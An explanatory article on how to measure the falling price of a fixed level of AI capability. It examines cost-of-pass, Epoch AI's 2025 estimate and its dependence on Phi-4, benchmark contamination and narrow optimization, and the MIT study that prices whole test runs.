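# Pitfalls in measuring the price of a fixed level of AI capability

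## What it means to hold capability fixed and follow the price

The price of a fixed capability level is the least money that a user must spend, at a given date, to reach a stated score or complete a stated task with an AI model. If a model stays on sale at the same price for a year while a newer, smaller model comes to match its results for a tenth of the money, the capability has become ten times cheaper. Economists want this figure to judge when AI undercuts human labour. People who plan for AI risks want it because a hobbyist may soon be able to afford a dangerous skill that only a large company can afford today. Published estimates of how fast the price falls range from almost no decline to a factor of 900 a year, and much of the spread comes from decisions about what to count as the price and the capability.

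### How developers charge for model use

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb, which the investment firm BOND repeats, is that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The rule is rough because each developer splits text differently. DoiT, a cloud-services company, gives about 1.88 tokens per word for Anthropic's recent Opus models and about 1.17 for OpenAI's GPT-5. At those ratios, the same page would cost about 60% more with Opus than with GPT-5 if both had the same price per token.

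Developers post one price for a million input tokens (what the user sends) and a higher one for a million output tokens (what the model writes). The bill for a query is the input price times the number of input tokens, plus the output price times the number of output tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out this formula and tests how well posted prices predict the bill. List prices have fallen from $30 for input and $60 for output for GPT-4 on its release in 2023 to $1.75 and $14 for GPT-5.2. But the number of tokens matters as much as their price, and it has become far less predictable since reasoning models arrived. Before they answer, these models write a long stretch of intermediate text, mostly hidden from the user, who pays for these "thinking tokens" at the output price.

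The price per token and the cost per run (tokens used multiplied by their price, for one pass through a test or task) can move in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both solved the same question from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, in much the same way. GPT-5.2 used 1,023 tokens, 461 of them for thinking, while Gemini 3 Flash used 12,335, of which 11,749 were for thinking. At list prices of $14 and $3 per million tokens, GPT-5.2's answer cost about 1.4 cents and Gemini's about 3.7 cents, or about two and a half times as much. Chen and colleagues compared eight models on nine sets of tasks and found that the model with the lower list price cost more to run in 55 of 252 comparisons. When they sent the same query to a single model repeatedly, the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7.

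Some developers also publish their models' parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can download and run them. Many hosting companies then sell access to the same open-weight model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect this competition to keep prices close to hardware costs, so they treat the price trend of open-weight models as the better gauge of technical progress. A closed model's price can also fall because a rival forces its owner to accept a thinner margin. However, comparing the two groups by price per token can mislead, because open-weight models tend to write more tokens for similar tasks, according to Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*.

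### The definition

Write s(x) for the score that a model reaches when a user spends x dollars on running it. The price of a level s* for model m is

P(m, s*) = the smallest x for which s(x) ≥ s*

and the market price at a given date is the minimum of P(m, s*) over all the models available on that date. METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, gives the single-model formula in a July 2026 note on metrics of model ability, under the name "expenditure at fixed score". Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, call much the same thing the "price of thought".

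Suppose model A scores 60 for $1 and 70 for $10, and then levels off at 72 however much the user spends. Its price for a score of 70 is $10. It has no price for a score of 75, because it can't reach that score. A developer now releases model B, which scores 70 for $2 and 75 for $5. The market price of a score of 70 has fallen fivefold. A score of 75 had no market price before and now costs $5, so that change can't be expressed as a rate of decline.

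Every price history therefore begins on the day some model first reaches the level, and the hardest levels, which are often the ones people worry about, have the shortest histories. The measure also misses much of the progress in AI. METR observes that it would capture all of that progress if each generation of models merely did what the last one did for less money, but doubts this and cites evidence that recent gains come mainly from tasks that earlier models could not do reliably or at all. A falling price for an old level also does not imply a falling price for the best available performance, which Gundlach and colleagues find has become more expensive over the same years.

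Hardly anyone measures the whole curve s(x). An evaluator usually runs a model through a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) at one setting and gets one point on the curve, a cost and a score. If that score is above s*, the cost is only an upper limit on the model's price for s*, since a shorter run might have been enough. Tracing the whole curve is difficult because a model may work differently from the start when it has a large budget, so its score after the first $10 of a $100 run may differ from its score in a run limited to $10. METR adds that x should ideally include every cost of the task, such as the cost of experiments the model has to run while optimising software, and not only the charge for tokens.

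The formula works best for a single task. On a benchmark, two models can both score 70% while solving different questions. METR thinks a pass rate is probably an adequate summary if all the tasks are equally valuable or if the same tasks are hard for every model, but is wary of claiming more.

### Cost of pass

Many tasks, such as writing a working program, have no partial score. A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the user wants to know the cost of a success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds. If an attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds 20% of the time, the user needs five attempts on average, and a success costs $0.50. Because this is an average, some users pay more. The first five attempts all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about one user in three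 pays more than $0.50. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost of pass, just as a model that never reaches s* has no price for it.

Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate works only if retries are independent. If a model scores 20% on a hundred problems because it always solves the same twenty and never the others, retrying gains nothing. The true cost of pass is $0.10 on each of those twenty problems and infinite on the other eighty. Dividing by the overall score gives $0.50, which is wrong for every problem. Erol and colleagues avoid this by computing the ratio for each problem separately and taking the cheapest option. They include a human expert's fee among the options so that the result stays finite where every model fails.

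The user must also be able to recognise a success. A computer can check some mathematical proofs cheaply, but somebody has to read all five drafts of a legal memo. If checking costs $1 an attempt, the success in the example costs ($0.10 + $1.00) / 0.2 = $5.50, eleven times the original figure, and a further fall in the price of tokens would hardly change it. Erol and colleagues leave checking costs out of their main results, though their framework can include them. METR quotes work by Brown and colleagues on repeated sampling, which found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt keeps growing over thousands of attempts. Where no automatic check exists, however, the usual methods for picking out the right answer stop improving after several hundred attempts.

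Erol and colleagues demonstrate the problem on their own measure. They told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer the multiple-choice science exam GPQA Diamond with random letters. Each question has four options, so the model is right a quarter of the time, and a correct answer costs four times as much as a single guess, or $0.00021. The best real entry costs $8.07 per correct answer, including expert fees for questions the model misses. The guesser looks far cheaper but is useless, because nobody can tell which of its answers are correct. Erol and colleagues recommend excluding such entries from the comparison or requiring several successes in a row.

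### Annual factors and log rates

A price that falls 13 times a year ends the year at one thirteenth of its starting level. The annual factor is 13, and the log rate is its natural logarithm, about 2.56 (e^2.56 ≈ 13). This is Roodman and Bye's headline rate, which they also express as a fall of 47% a quarter. Each quarter leaves 53% of the price, so after four quarters 0.53^4, or about one thirteenth, remains.

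Log rates are better for comparing studies because annual factors exaggerate differences. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported price declines of between 9 and 900 times a year. The larger factor is a hundred times the smaller, but the corresponding log rates, 6.80 and 2.20, differ by a factor of only about three. The time prices take to fall by a given amount differs by the same factor. A thousandfold fall takes a little over three years at the slow rate and about one year at the fast one.

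Some researchers give halving times instead. For competition mathematics between May 2024 and February 2025, Erol and colleagues found that the cost of pass halved every 2.6 months on the MATH-500 benchmark and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. These halving times are equivalent to annual declines by factors of 24.5 and 3.2, or log rates of 3.20 and 1.17. However, their fitted curve is an exponential decline plus a constant floor, and the halving times describe only the declining part. Wherever the floor is above zero, the total cost falls more slowly than these rates.

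### Three ways to build a price series

The simplest method is to fix a benchmark score and record, for each month, the lowest price among the models on sale that reach it. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate uses this method, with thresholds set by the scores of milestone models such as GPT-4. The method stays close to the definition, but the price series depends on a handful of models. A single cheap model whose score overstates its capability can set the price until a cheaper model reaches the threshold.

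A regression of price on score and date uses more of the data. Gundlach and colleagues fit

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

where the price is the cost of running the whole benchmark. The coefficient c is the yearly change in log price at a given score, so a value of −2 would mean a log rate of 2 and an annual factor of about 7.4. The logit, ln(Y / (1 − Y)) for a score Y between 0 and 1, stretches the ends of the scale, so that a step from 90% to 95% counts for nearly twice as much as a step from 50% to 60%. In their main analysis they keep only models on or near the price-performance frontier, meaning that they drop any model that an earlier one beats on both price and score. They reason that a buyer who cares about money would not choose the rest. A pooled regression of this kind imposes one rate of decline on easy and hard scores alike, and for that reason they also fit the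 trend separately within bands of scores.

Statisticians who compile price indices have long faced the same difficulty with computers, which improve every year at similar prices. They use a quality-adjusted, or hedonic, index, which estimates by regression how price varies with quality and then tracks the price of a constant level of quality as products change. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies this method to AI services, measuring quality on a capability scale estimated from many public benchmarks. It contrasts the result with a matched-model index, which compares each product only with itself. Suppose a model costs $10 a run in January and still costs $10 in December, but by then a new model achieves the same score for $1. A matched-model index records no change, while the cheapest-model method records a tenfold fall. Estimates that prices fell by "almost nothing" come from matched-model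 indices, which accurately measure price changes for individual products but not for a fixed level of capability.

### "LLMflation" and the interest of safety planners

The idea became widely known through Guido Appenzeller's *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024), a post for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that funds AI companies. Appenzeller tracked the price of the cheapest model that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could reach that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, did it for $0.06. The price had fallen by a factor of 1,000, or 10 per year (a log rate of 2.30). For a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach in March 2023, the price fell by a factor of about 62 in roughly 20 months, or about 12 per year (a log rate of 2.48).

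The agreement between the two thresholds is reassuring, but the evidence is thin. Random guessing scores 25 on a test with four options, so 42 is a low bar. The search covered only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and Meta's Llama series, and some of the test scores came from the developers. The prices are per token. Appenzeller notes that o1, a reasoning model and OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch, but a reasoning model may write many times more tokens. Appenzeller also concedes that developers can train on MMLU, by accident or on purpose, but still considers a price fall of an order of magnitude a year beyond question.

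The tenfold figure soon reached people who work on AI safety. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a post on LessWrong, a forum many of them read, cites it alongside Epoch AI's range. The post also shows smaller declines for open-license models alone, which suggests that part of the overall decline may reflect competition rather than better technology. Epoch AI's Ben Cottier presented the trend at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, in a talk called *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the cost of running reasoning models would slow AI progress. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the burden might not last, because the cost of any given capability level falls so quickly.

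Most safeguards sit with the few developers who can build and run the strongest models. Those developers can test a model before release, refuse certain requests and close abusive accounts, but none of this binds someone who runs a comparable open-weight model at home a year or two later. Policy planners need to know how long that interval lasts, and a steady rate of price decline seems to offer an answer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) says that today's capabilities will soon be very cheap and that their arrival on consumer hardware matters for policy. This spread from a few developers to many actors with small budgets is called proliferation. Forecasts of it depend on the assumption that next year's cheap model will have the same ability as today's expensive one, and the only evidence is usually that both reach the same score.

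### How a score can stop standing for an ability

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recall. If every model had seen the questions equally, the measured rate of price decline might still be accurate. But public benchmarks circulate more widely each year, so later, cheaper models have usually had more chances to see them, which makes the price appear to fall faster than it has. Erol and colleagues warn that contamination may make their own results optimistic.

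A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum, so it no longer separates them. METR cites a case from the UK's AI Security Institute, which capped its models at 2.5 million tokens because without the cap they succeeded too often for it to calculate how long a task they could handle. The price of reaching a threshold on a saturated benchmark may keep falling, but it is less and less related to what the best models can do.

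Narrow optimization means training or selecting a model in ways that raise its test score more than they raise the ability the test is meant to measure. A developer can do this without any leaked questions, either by training a model on thousands of new exercises in the style of the test or by making twenty versions and publishing the one that happens to score highest. The result will be a cheap model that meets the threshold but does worse than its score suggests on slightly different work.

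## Epoch AI's 2025 estimate: between 9 and 900 times a year

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in a short March 2025 study that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The median is 50. Epoch AI also published the prices and scores behind each trend, and repeating the fits shows that the top of the range depends on one small Microsoft model, Phi-4.

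### From prices to an annual rate

The study covers six benchmarks. GPQA Diamond and MMLU are multiple-choice exams, MATH-500 and the harder MATH level 5 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises. Chatbot Arena rates chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

Epoch AI gave each model a single price per million tokens, an average of its input and output prices with the input price weighted three times as heavily. GPT-4, at $30 for input and $60 for output, comes to (3 × 30 + 60) / 4 = $37.50. Epoch AI used the developer's price if the developer sold access to the model, and otherwise the median price across the companies that hosted it. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) found that prices for the same model often differ tenfold between providers. When a price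 changed after release, Epoch AI entered the new price as a separate observation with its own date.

Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models, because a comparison by price per token would make them look cheaper than they are.

Each threshold is the score of a model that beat all its predecessors on a benchmark. For each threshold, the researchers went through the models in order of release and kept any that reached it at a lower price than every earlier model that had reached it. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price against date, and reported the result only if the line had at least four points. The slope of the line, with its sign reversed, is the log rate of decline.

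The published table contains 21 such lines, each with between four and nine points. The two slowest are for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on MMLU and HumanEval, and both fall by a factor of about 9 a year. On MMLU, the price of that level fell from $2.00 in March 2023 to $0.07 in October 2024. The fastest line is for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond. The lines overlap heavily, with 119 points in total but only 36 distinct observations by Epoch AI's count. So the median of 50 does not summarise 21 independent measurements, and one unusual model can move many lines at once.

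Epoch AI found that the fastest trends start after January 2024. When the researchers dropped all earlier data, the median rate of decline rose from 50 to 200 times a year (a log rate of 5.30), and rates rose even for levels that models had first reached before 2024. They took this as a sign that price declines had recently sped up. That may be right, but a line fitted to a single year of data has fewer points and covers a shorter period, so chance alone will produce more very steep slopes. The researchers were cautious about whether the fastest declines would continue, and Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is only 13 times a year.

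### Four models in seven months

The figure of 900 is for the price of scoring 53% on GPQA Diamond, the score GPT-4o reached in May 2024. The trend line has four points, each a model, and covers seven months. The table below lists those four models, followed by the two that would have set the price without Phi-4.

| Model | Days after GPT-4o | Price per million tokens | ln(price) | GPQA Diamond score |
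|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | $7.50 | 2.015 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 38 | $6.00 | 1.792 | 56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September) | 134 | $2.19 | 0.784 | 61 |
| Phi-4 | 214 | $0.12 | −2.120 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 227 | $0.48 | −0.734 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 268 | $0.18 | −1.715 | 62 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash score higher than Phi-4, but they came out later and cost more, so Epoch AI's rule excludes them from the line.

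The least-squares slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the number of days, y is ln(price), and the bars mark averages. For the first four models, t̄ is 96.5 and ȳ is 0.618. The top of the fraction comes to −519.0 and the bottom to 27,947, so b is −0.01857 a day, or −6.78 a year. Since e^6.78 is about 880, the price falls about 880 times a year, which Epoch AI rounds to 900.

If we remove Phi-4 and add the two models that its price had excluded, we have five points, with t̄ = 133.4 and ȳ = 0.428. The numerator is −738.8 and the denominator is 53,775, so b is −0.01374 a day, or −5.01 a year. The price then falls by a factor of about 150 a year.

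The change is modest in log terms, from 6.78 to 5.01, and a thousandfold fall takes about 16 and a half months instead of about 12. But the annual factor, the number people quote, drops to roughly a sixth of its earlier value. The first three models alone would give about 31 times a year, though Epoch AI would not have reported a line fitted to three points.

A slope fitted to four points is very uncertain. The standard error of the log rate is 1.7, so the range within one standard error runs from about 160 to 4,800 times a year.

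The table also tracks GPT-4o's level on Chatbot Arena, which is a useful cross-check because that line doesn't include Phi-4. The same fit there gives about 170 times a year (a log rate of 5.14), close to the GPQA figure without Phi-4.

### How far one model reaches

Phi-4 is the last point on 9 of the 21 lines: three on GPQA Diamond, two on MATH-500, all three on MATH level 5 and one on HumanEval. Removing it does not always slow the decline in price. These are the refitted annual factors for six of the nine lines, with log rates in brackets.

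| Benchmark and level | With Phi-4 | Without Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 | 42 (3.75) | 75 (4.32) |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 Turbo | 47 (3.85) | 34 (3.52) |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o | 880 (6.78) | 150 (5.01) |
| MATH-500, GPT-4 Turbo | 173 (5.15) | 285 (5.65) |
| MATH-500, GPT-4o | 710 (6.57) | only three points left |
| MATH level 5, GPT-4o | 710 (6.57) | only three points left |

On two of these lines, Gemini 1.5 Flash had already brought the price down to $0.13 months before Phi-4 arrived at $0.12, so removing Phi-4 makes the decline look steeper. On the two mathematics lines at GPT-4o's level, removing Phi-4 leaves three points, too few to meet Epoch AI's minimum, so those lines drop out. The fastest of the 19 remaining lines falls by a factor of about 285 a year, which would have been the top of the published range if Microsoft had not released Phi-4.

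The cheapest model listed at GPT-4 Turbo's level on Chatbot Arena is a September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, at $0.13. Phi-4 cost $0.12 but is not on that list. It is listed among the models that reach the original GPT-4's Arena rating, so its own rating must lie between those of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Yet Phi-4 beats GPT-4 Turbo on GPQA Diamond and on both mathematics tests, including by 29 points on MATH level 5. Arena ratings are flawed, since developers can tune a model to please voters, but Phi-4's lower rating would still give a buyer reason to hesitate before substituting it for GPT-4 Turbo.

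### A tie at 53%

Phi-4's GPQA score in the table is 53%, exactly the threshold. If it had scored 52%, it would not have qualified, the line would have fallen by a factor of about 150 a year, and the top of Epoch AI's range would have been the factor of 710 from the mathematics tests.

GPQA Diamond can't measure differences of one point. Epoch AI runs most models on it 16 times and still reports a standard error of about 3 points. Its average for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 55%, while the developer had claimed 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in how the two ran the test. For the price study, Epoch AI compared 33 of its own GPQA evaluations with those of Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that supplied most of the study's scores. The two differed by 2.9 points on average, and neither tended to be higher.

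Errors of this size would mostly cancel out in an average over many models, but not when a study picks the cheapest model above a given score. Suppose ten cheap models all have a true ability of 50%, and each gets a measured score with an independent error of 3 points. Each has a 16% chance of scoring 53% or more, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%. That model then sets the price of a 53% score, although none of the ten has that true ability. Errors in the other direction don't offset this, because a cheap model that scores too low isn't picked.

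The choice of thresholds has the opposite effect. A record score is also more likely than most to be a lucky one, so a threshold set at a record tends to be slightly too high, and later models take longer to reach it. How far the two effects offset each other depends on how many cheap models score close to the threshold.

The evidence suggests that Phi-4 did not qualify by luck. Epoch AI's *Phi-4* page lists it at 56% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 53% in the price table, and lists the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at only 48%. In Microsoft's own tests, Phi-4 scored 56.1% and GPT-4o scored 50.6%. The tie at 53% therefore probably understates Phi-4's performance on this test.

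But using the higher score would have removed a trend line from the results, even though the difference between the two scores is within measurement error. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a threshold of 56%, and the line at that level has four points: Claude, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the price table had given Phi-4 a score of 56%, Phi-4 would have replaced the last two, which are later and more expensive. That would have left three points, too few for Epoch AI to keep the line.

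### How Microsoft trained Phi-4

Narrow optimization is a separate worry from luck. Phi-4 might reliably score 56% on GPQA Diamond and still be much less capable than GPT-4o if Microsoft trained it in ways that suit exams. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes the training in enough detail to judge this.

Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, which makes it cheap to run. Synthetic text, written by other models, made up 40% of its training data, and rewritten web pages another 15%. The Microsoft team produced the synthetic text by having language models turn passages from web pages, books and code into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks. Phi-4 trained on the 290 billion tokens of synthetic text nearly 14 times. The team also collected tens of millions of problems and solutions from public websites and existing datasets. For some of the synthetic data, it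 selected questions of the right difficulty by generating several answers to each question and discarding the questions on which all the answers agreed or none did.

The later stages of training resemble exam practice even more closely. In one stage, the team trained Phi-4 on pairs of better and worse continuations, chosen at the points in a solution where a single token changes the chance of a correct answer. Just over half of the roughly 250,000 pairs came from multiple-choice questions, and most of the rest came from mathematics. Before this stage, Phi-4 scored 47.3% on GPQA Diamond, too low to meet GPT-4o's threshold. It scored 53.6% after the stage and 56.1% after a further round in which GPT-4o judged complete answers.

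None of this requires leaked questions, and Abdin and colleagues tried to filter them out. They searched the training text for overlaps with 20 benchmarks, including GPQA, MATH, MMLU and HumanEval. They counted text as contaminated if it shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, unless the phrase was a common one, or if a large enough share of seven-word sequences matched. The filter caught, for instance, a word problem about the average weight of oarsmen that differed only slightly from a test question. They concede that such filters can miss rephrased questions, which is a real weakness for a model whose training data includes so much rewritten text.

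The Phi-4 team's best evidence against memorisation is a test on new questions. The AMC 10 and AMC 12, entry-level contests on the route to the American mathematics olympiad, took place in November 2024, after the team had finished collecting training data. The four papers contain 78 distinct questions. Phi-4 averaged more than 89 points out of 150 and beat much larger models, including GPT-4o. The team had seen the scores of two other final candidates before choosing this model, though it says it chose on other grounds. All three scored above 89, so the choice can't have affected the result much. Memorised answers therefore do not explain Phi-4's mathematics scores. The result does not rule out memorisation on GPQA, which covers science, although the team notes that GPQA's questions are original and do not appear on the web.

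Outside exam questions, Phi-4 does much worse. Microsoft's own results include the following comparisons with GPT-4o and with GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's cheaper version.

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 56.1 | 40.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 63.0 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.0 | 9.9 | 39.4 |
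| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 47.6 | 48.1 | 57.6 |
| PhiBench (Microsoft's internal test) | 56.2 | 58.7 | 72.4 |

Microsoft trained Phi-4 to decline questions it could not answer, which makes the model more useful but lowers its SimpleQA score. Even so, Abdin and colleagues estimate that small models can answer only 5 to 10% of these questions. They do consider the IFEval result a real weakness, because Phi-4 has trouble producing a table in a strict format or keeping to a prescribed style. They also report that it sometimes invents a biography when a user asks about a plausible but unknown name, and that they tuned it more for single questions than for long conversations.

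PhiBench is the most informative of these tests. The Microsoft team wrote its questions for this purpose, kept them out of the training data, and made them broader than the public benchmarks, with tasks such as debugging a program or finding the error in a proof. The team also used PhiBench to guide Phi-4's training, which should have helped the model. GPT-4o still scores 16 points higher than Phi-4, and GPT-4o mini scores slightly higher too.

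One piece of evidence in Phi-4's favour is that it ties with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on Epoch AI's broad capability index, which combines many benchmarks. However, the scores on Phi-4's page prominently feature mathematics and science tests, where it is strongest.

Phi-4's exam scores seem genuine, and in late 2024 anyone could buy GPT-4o's performance on science and mathematics exams for $0.12 per million tokens, but not GPT-4o's general ability at that price. The 880-fold rate is a fair but uncertain measure of how fast the price of that exam performance fell, and it badly overstates how fast the price of general ability fell.

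### A level just above guessing

Epoch AI's headline example, a different line on the same benchmark, is the price of matching GPT-4 on what the study describes as PhD-level science questions. That price fell by a factor of 40 per year (a log rate of 3.69). GPT-4 scored 33% on those questions, only 8 percentage points above random guessing.

If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, a score of 33% implies k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.33, so k is 0.11, or about one question in nine. For the 53% threshold, k is 0.37. With a standard error of 3 points, 33% is less than three standard errors above the 25% expected from random choice. A model that could answer only one question in twenty would average about 29% and reach 33% roughly one time in thirteen. Claude 3 Haiku, which brought the price on this line down from $6.00 to $0.50, scored exactly 33%.

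Epoch AI had no direct GPQA result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so it based the threshold on the June 2023 version's score. It assumed the two would score similarly because they had done so on many other benchmarks.

The price also fell unevenly. Between late February and early May 2024 it dropped from $6.00 to $0.13, a factor of 46 in 74 days. Over the next seven months it fell only to $0.12. An annual rate of 40 averages a sudden drop with long stretches of slower change, so it would be a poor guide to the price on any particular date. For example, the fitted line passes through $0.70 on the day the actual price reached $0.13.

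The estimated price of matching GPT-4 falls more slowly on a benchmark where its score is well above chance. On MMLU, where GPT-4 scored 86%, a refit of Epoch AI's data gives a decline of about 16 times a year (a log rate of 2.75). Phi-4 scored about 85%, a point too low for its price to count. The MMLU threshold excludes models that know little of the material, many of which pass the GPQA threshold. GPQA Diamond has since stopped being useful at the top of the scale too. The best score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard in September 2026 was 95.45%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

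### Epoch AI's own caveats

Epoch AI notes that developers may train on benchmark questions by accident, or use what they know about a benchmark to shape training, and that either can raise a score without any wider gain in ability. It says the second practice seems to have become more common since 2024. The fastest price declines in its study date from the same period, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from models that are better suited to the tests. The study cannot separate this effect from a real fall in cost.

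They also point out that a benchmark score leaves out things users pay for, such as speed, and that their data may lack some cheap models. They think missing models are unlikely to change much, because the cheapest model at a given level tends to be well known. A single model can matter a lot, as the fits above show, but one that nobody noticed would probably have less influence than Phi-4. Thinner profit margins could also explain some of the price drops, but the researchers found no clear evidence of this.

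In their most useful check, the researchers compared the decline in token price with the decline in the cost of running the evaluation itself, for the six trends where they could estimate that cost. The largest gap was at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where evaluation cost fell by a factor of 200 a year and token price by a factor of 400. The natural logarithms of these factors are 5.30 and 5.99, a difference of about 12%. (The four models in the published table give a factor of about 240 for token price at this level, so the check probably used a somewhat different selection.) Price per token was therefore a reasonable substitute for evaluation cost for models that do not reason at length. This result does not extend to reasoning models, which the study left out, and for this reason a later study from MIT priced the whole test run.

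## The MIT study: pricing the whole test run instead of the token

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT first presented their study in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They find that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year among the best-value models. This is around the bottom of Epoch AI's 2025 range. Other choices of models and scores within the same dataset give factors from 1.2 to 31.

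Few evaluators publish what a test run costs, so the team reconstructed the figures. Artificial Analysis lists current token prices, and the Internet Archive has saved copies of those pages since April 2024. From these copies the team took the lowest input and output price for each model, up to November 2025. Epoch AI publishes how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. Multiplying those tokens by their prices gives the cost of the run. A price cut adds a new data point for the same model, so GPQA Diamond has nearly 140 prices for 93 models. The team dropped price increases because these usually meant only that a cheap host had stopped offering an old model.

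This method matters most for reasoning models. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that thinking tokens make up a median of 94.7% of the cost of a run with reasoning switched on. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their bills without charging for thinking tokens, the number of cases in which the model with the lower list price cost more fell by 70%. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a revised version of their study finds such reversals in about one in three of 336 comparisons, up from about one in five in the first version.

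### The decline at a fixed score

The team regresses log price on score and date separately for each benchmark. For frontier models on GPQA Diamond, the date coefficient is −1.67, so a run costs e^−1.67, or 19%, of what a run with the same score cost a year earlier, which means the price falls by a factor of 5.3 a year.

| Benchmark | Models | Annual factor (90% interval) | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
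| GPQA Diamond | Frontier | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 1.67 |
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, open-weight | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 1.53 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) | 1.33 |
| GPQA Diamond | All open-weight | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.4) | 0.19 |
| AIME | Frontier | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 2.46 |
| AIME | Frontier, open-weight | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 1.54 |
| AIME | All | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) | 1.94 |
| AIME | All open-weight | 2.7 (1.4 to 5.2) | 0.98 |
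| SWE-bench Verified | Frontier | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) | 1.54 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) | 0.47 |

"AIME" here means a set of mock exams in the style of the competition. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real bugs in software projects and has its own flaws, has only 13 frontier data points. The interval for its annual price change runs from a rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall, so the result is compatible with no decline, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge.

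The intervals are probably too narrow because the regression treats every data point as independent, even though several prices for one model share the same score and token count.

### The best-value models and all the others

Prices fall more slowly on every benchmark when models that an earlier model beats on both score and price are added back. The effect is greatest for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, where the factor drops from 4.6 to 1.2 and the interval includes 1, which would mean no decline.

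Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers are aiming at something else, such as speed or an ability that the benchmark doesn't test. A model built to respond quickly looks like poor value on a science exam, so they do not conclude that progress is slower outside the frontier. In an earlier post, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found the same gap and wrote that they did not quite know why it existed in a competitive market.

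Part of the gap would appear even if no developer were improving. Suppose ten models with the same score come out over a year, with prices drawn at random between $1 and $100 (spread evenly on a log scale). The first model is on the frontier at any price, and each later one joins only if it is cheaper than all the models before it. The first will typically cost about $10 and the cheapest of the ten about $1.50. The frontier price therefore falls more than sixfold, even though newer models are no cheaper on average.

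Buyers benefit from that fall because they can switch to the cheapest model, so the frontier rate is the better measure of the price of a fixed capability level. But it is a poor measure of technical progress. Cheap models like Phi-4, whose scores overstate their general ability, can also distort the frontier rate, as they distorted Epoch AI's estimate.

### Slow at the bottom, fast at the top

The team also sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and fitted the cheapest models in each band separately. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top band (a log rate of 3.43) and 1.7 a year in the lowest (0.53). Over three years, these rates would cut the price by a factor of about 30,000 in the top band and about 5 in the lowest. The pooled rate, a factor of 5.3 a year, would cut it by a factor of about 150 in both bands.

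Gundlach and colleagues offer two technical explanations for why prices fell faster in the top band. Developers of strong models may rely more on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, or on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. The difference could also be due to timing. Models reached the top band last, and the first models to reach any level tend to be expensive, so the faster decline may reflect the steep early part of a decline that every level goes through.

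The top band also has little data. In a reply under the earlier post, a team member said that a similar analysis had only two points for GPQA scores above 70%. In the middle band, from 40% to 60%, the team found no good fit. The overall price in that band drops suddenly, with no matching drop among open-weight models, and the team suspects that competition caused it.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

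A price can fall because chips improve, sellers accept thinner margins, or developers find ways to get the same answer with less computation. The distinction matters for forecasts because margins can't shrink forever.

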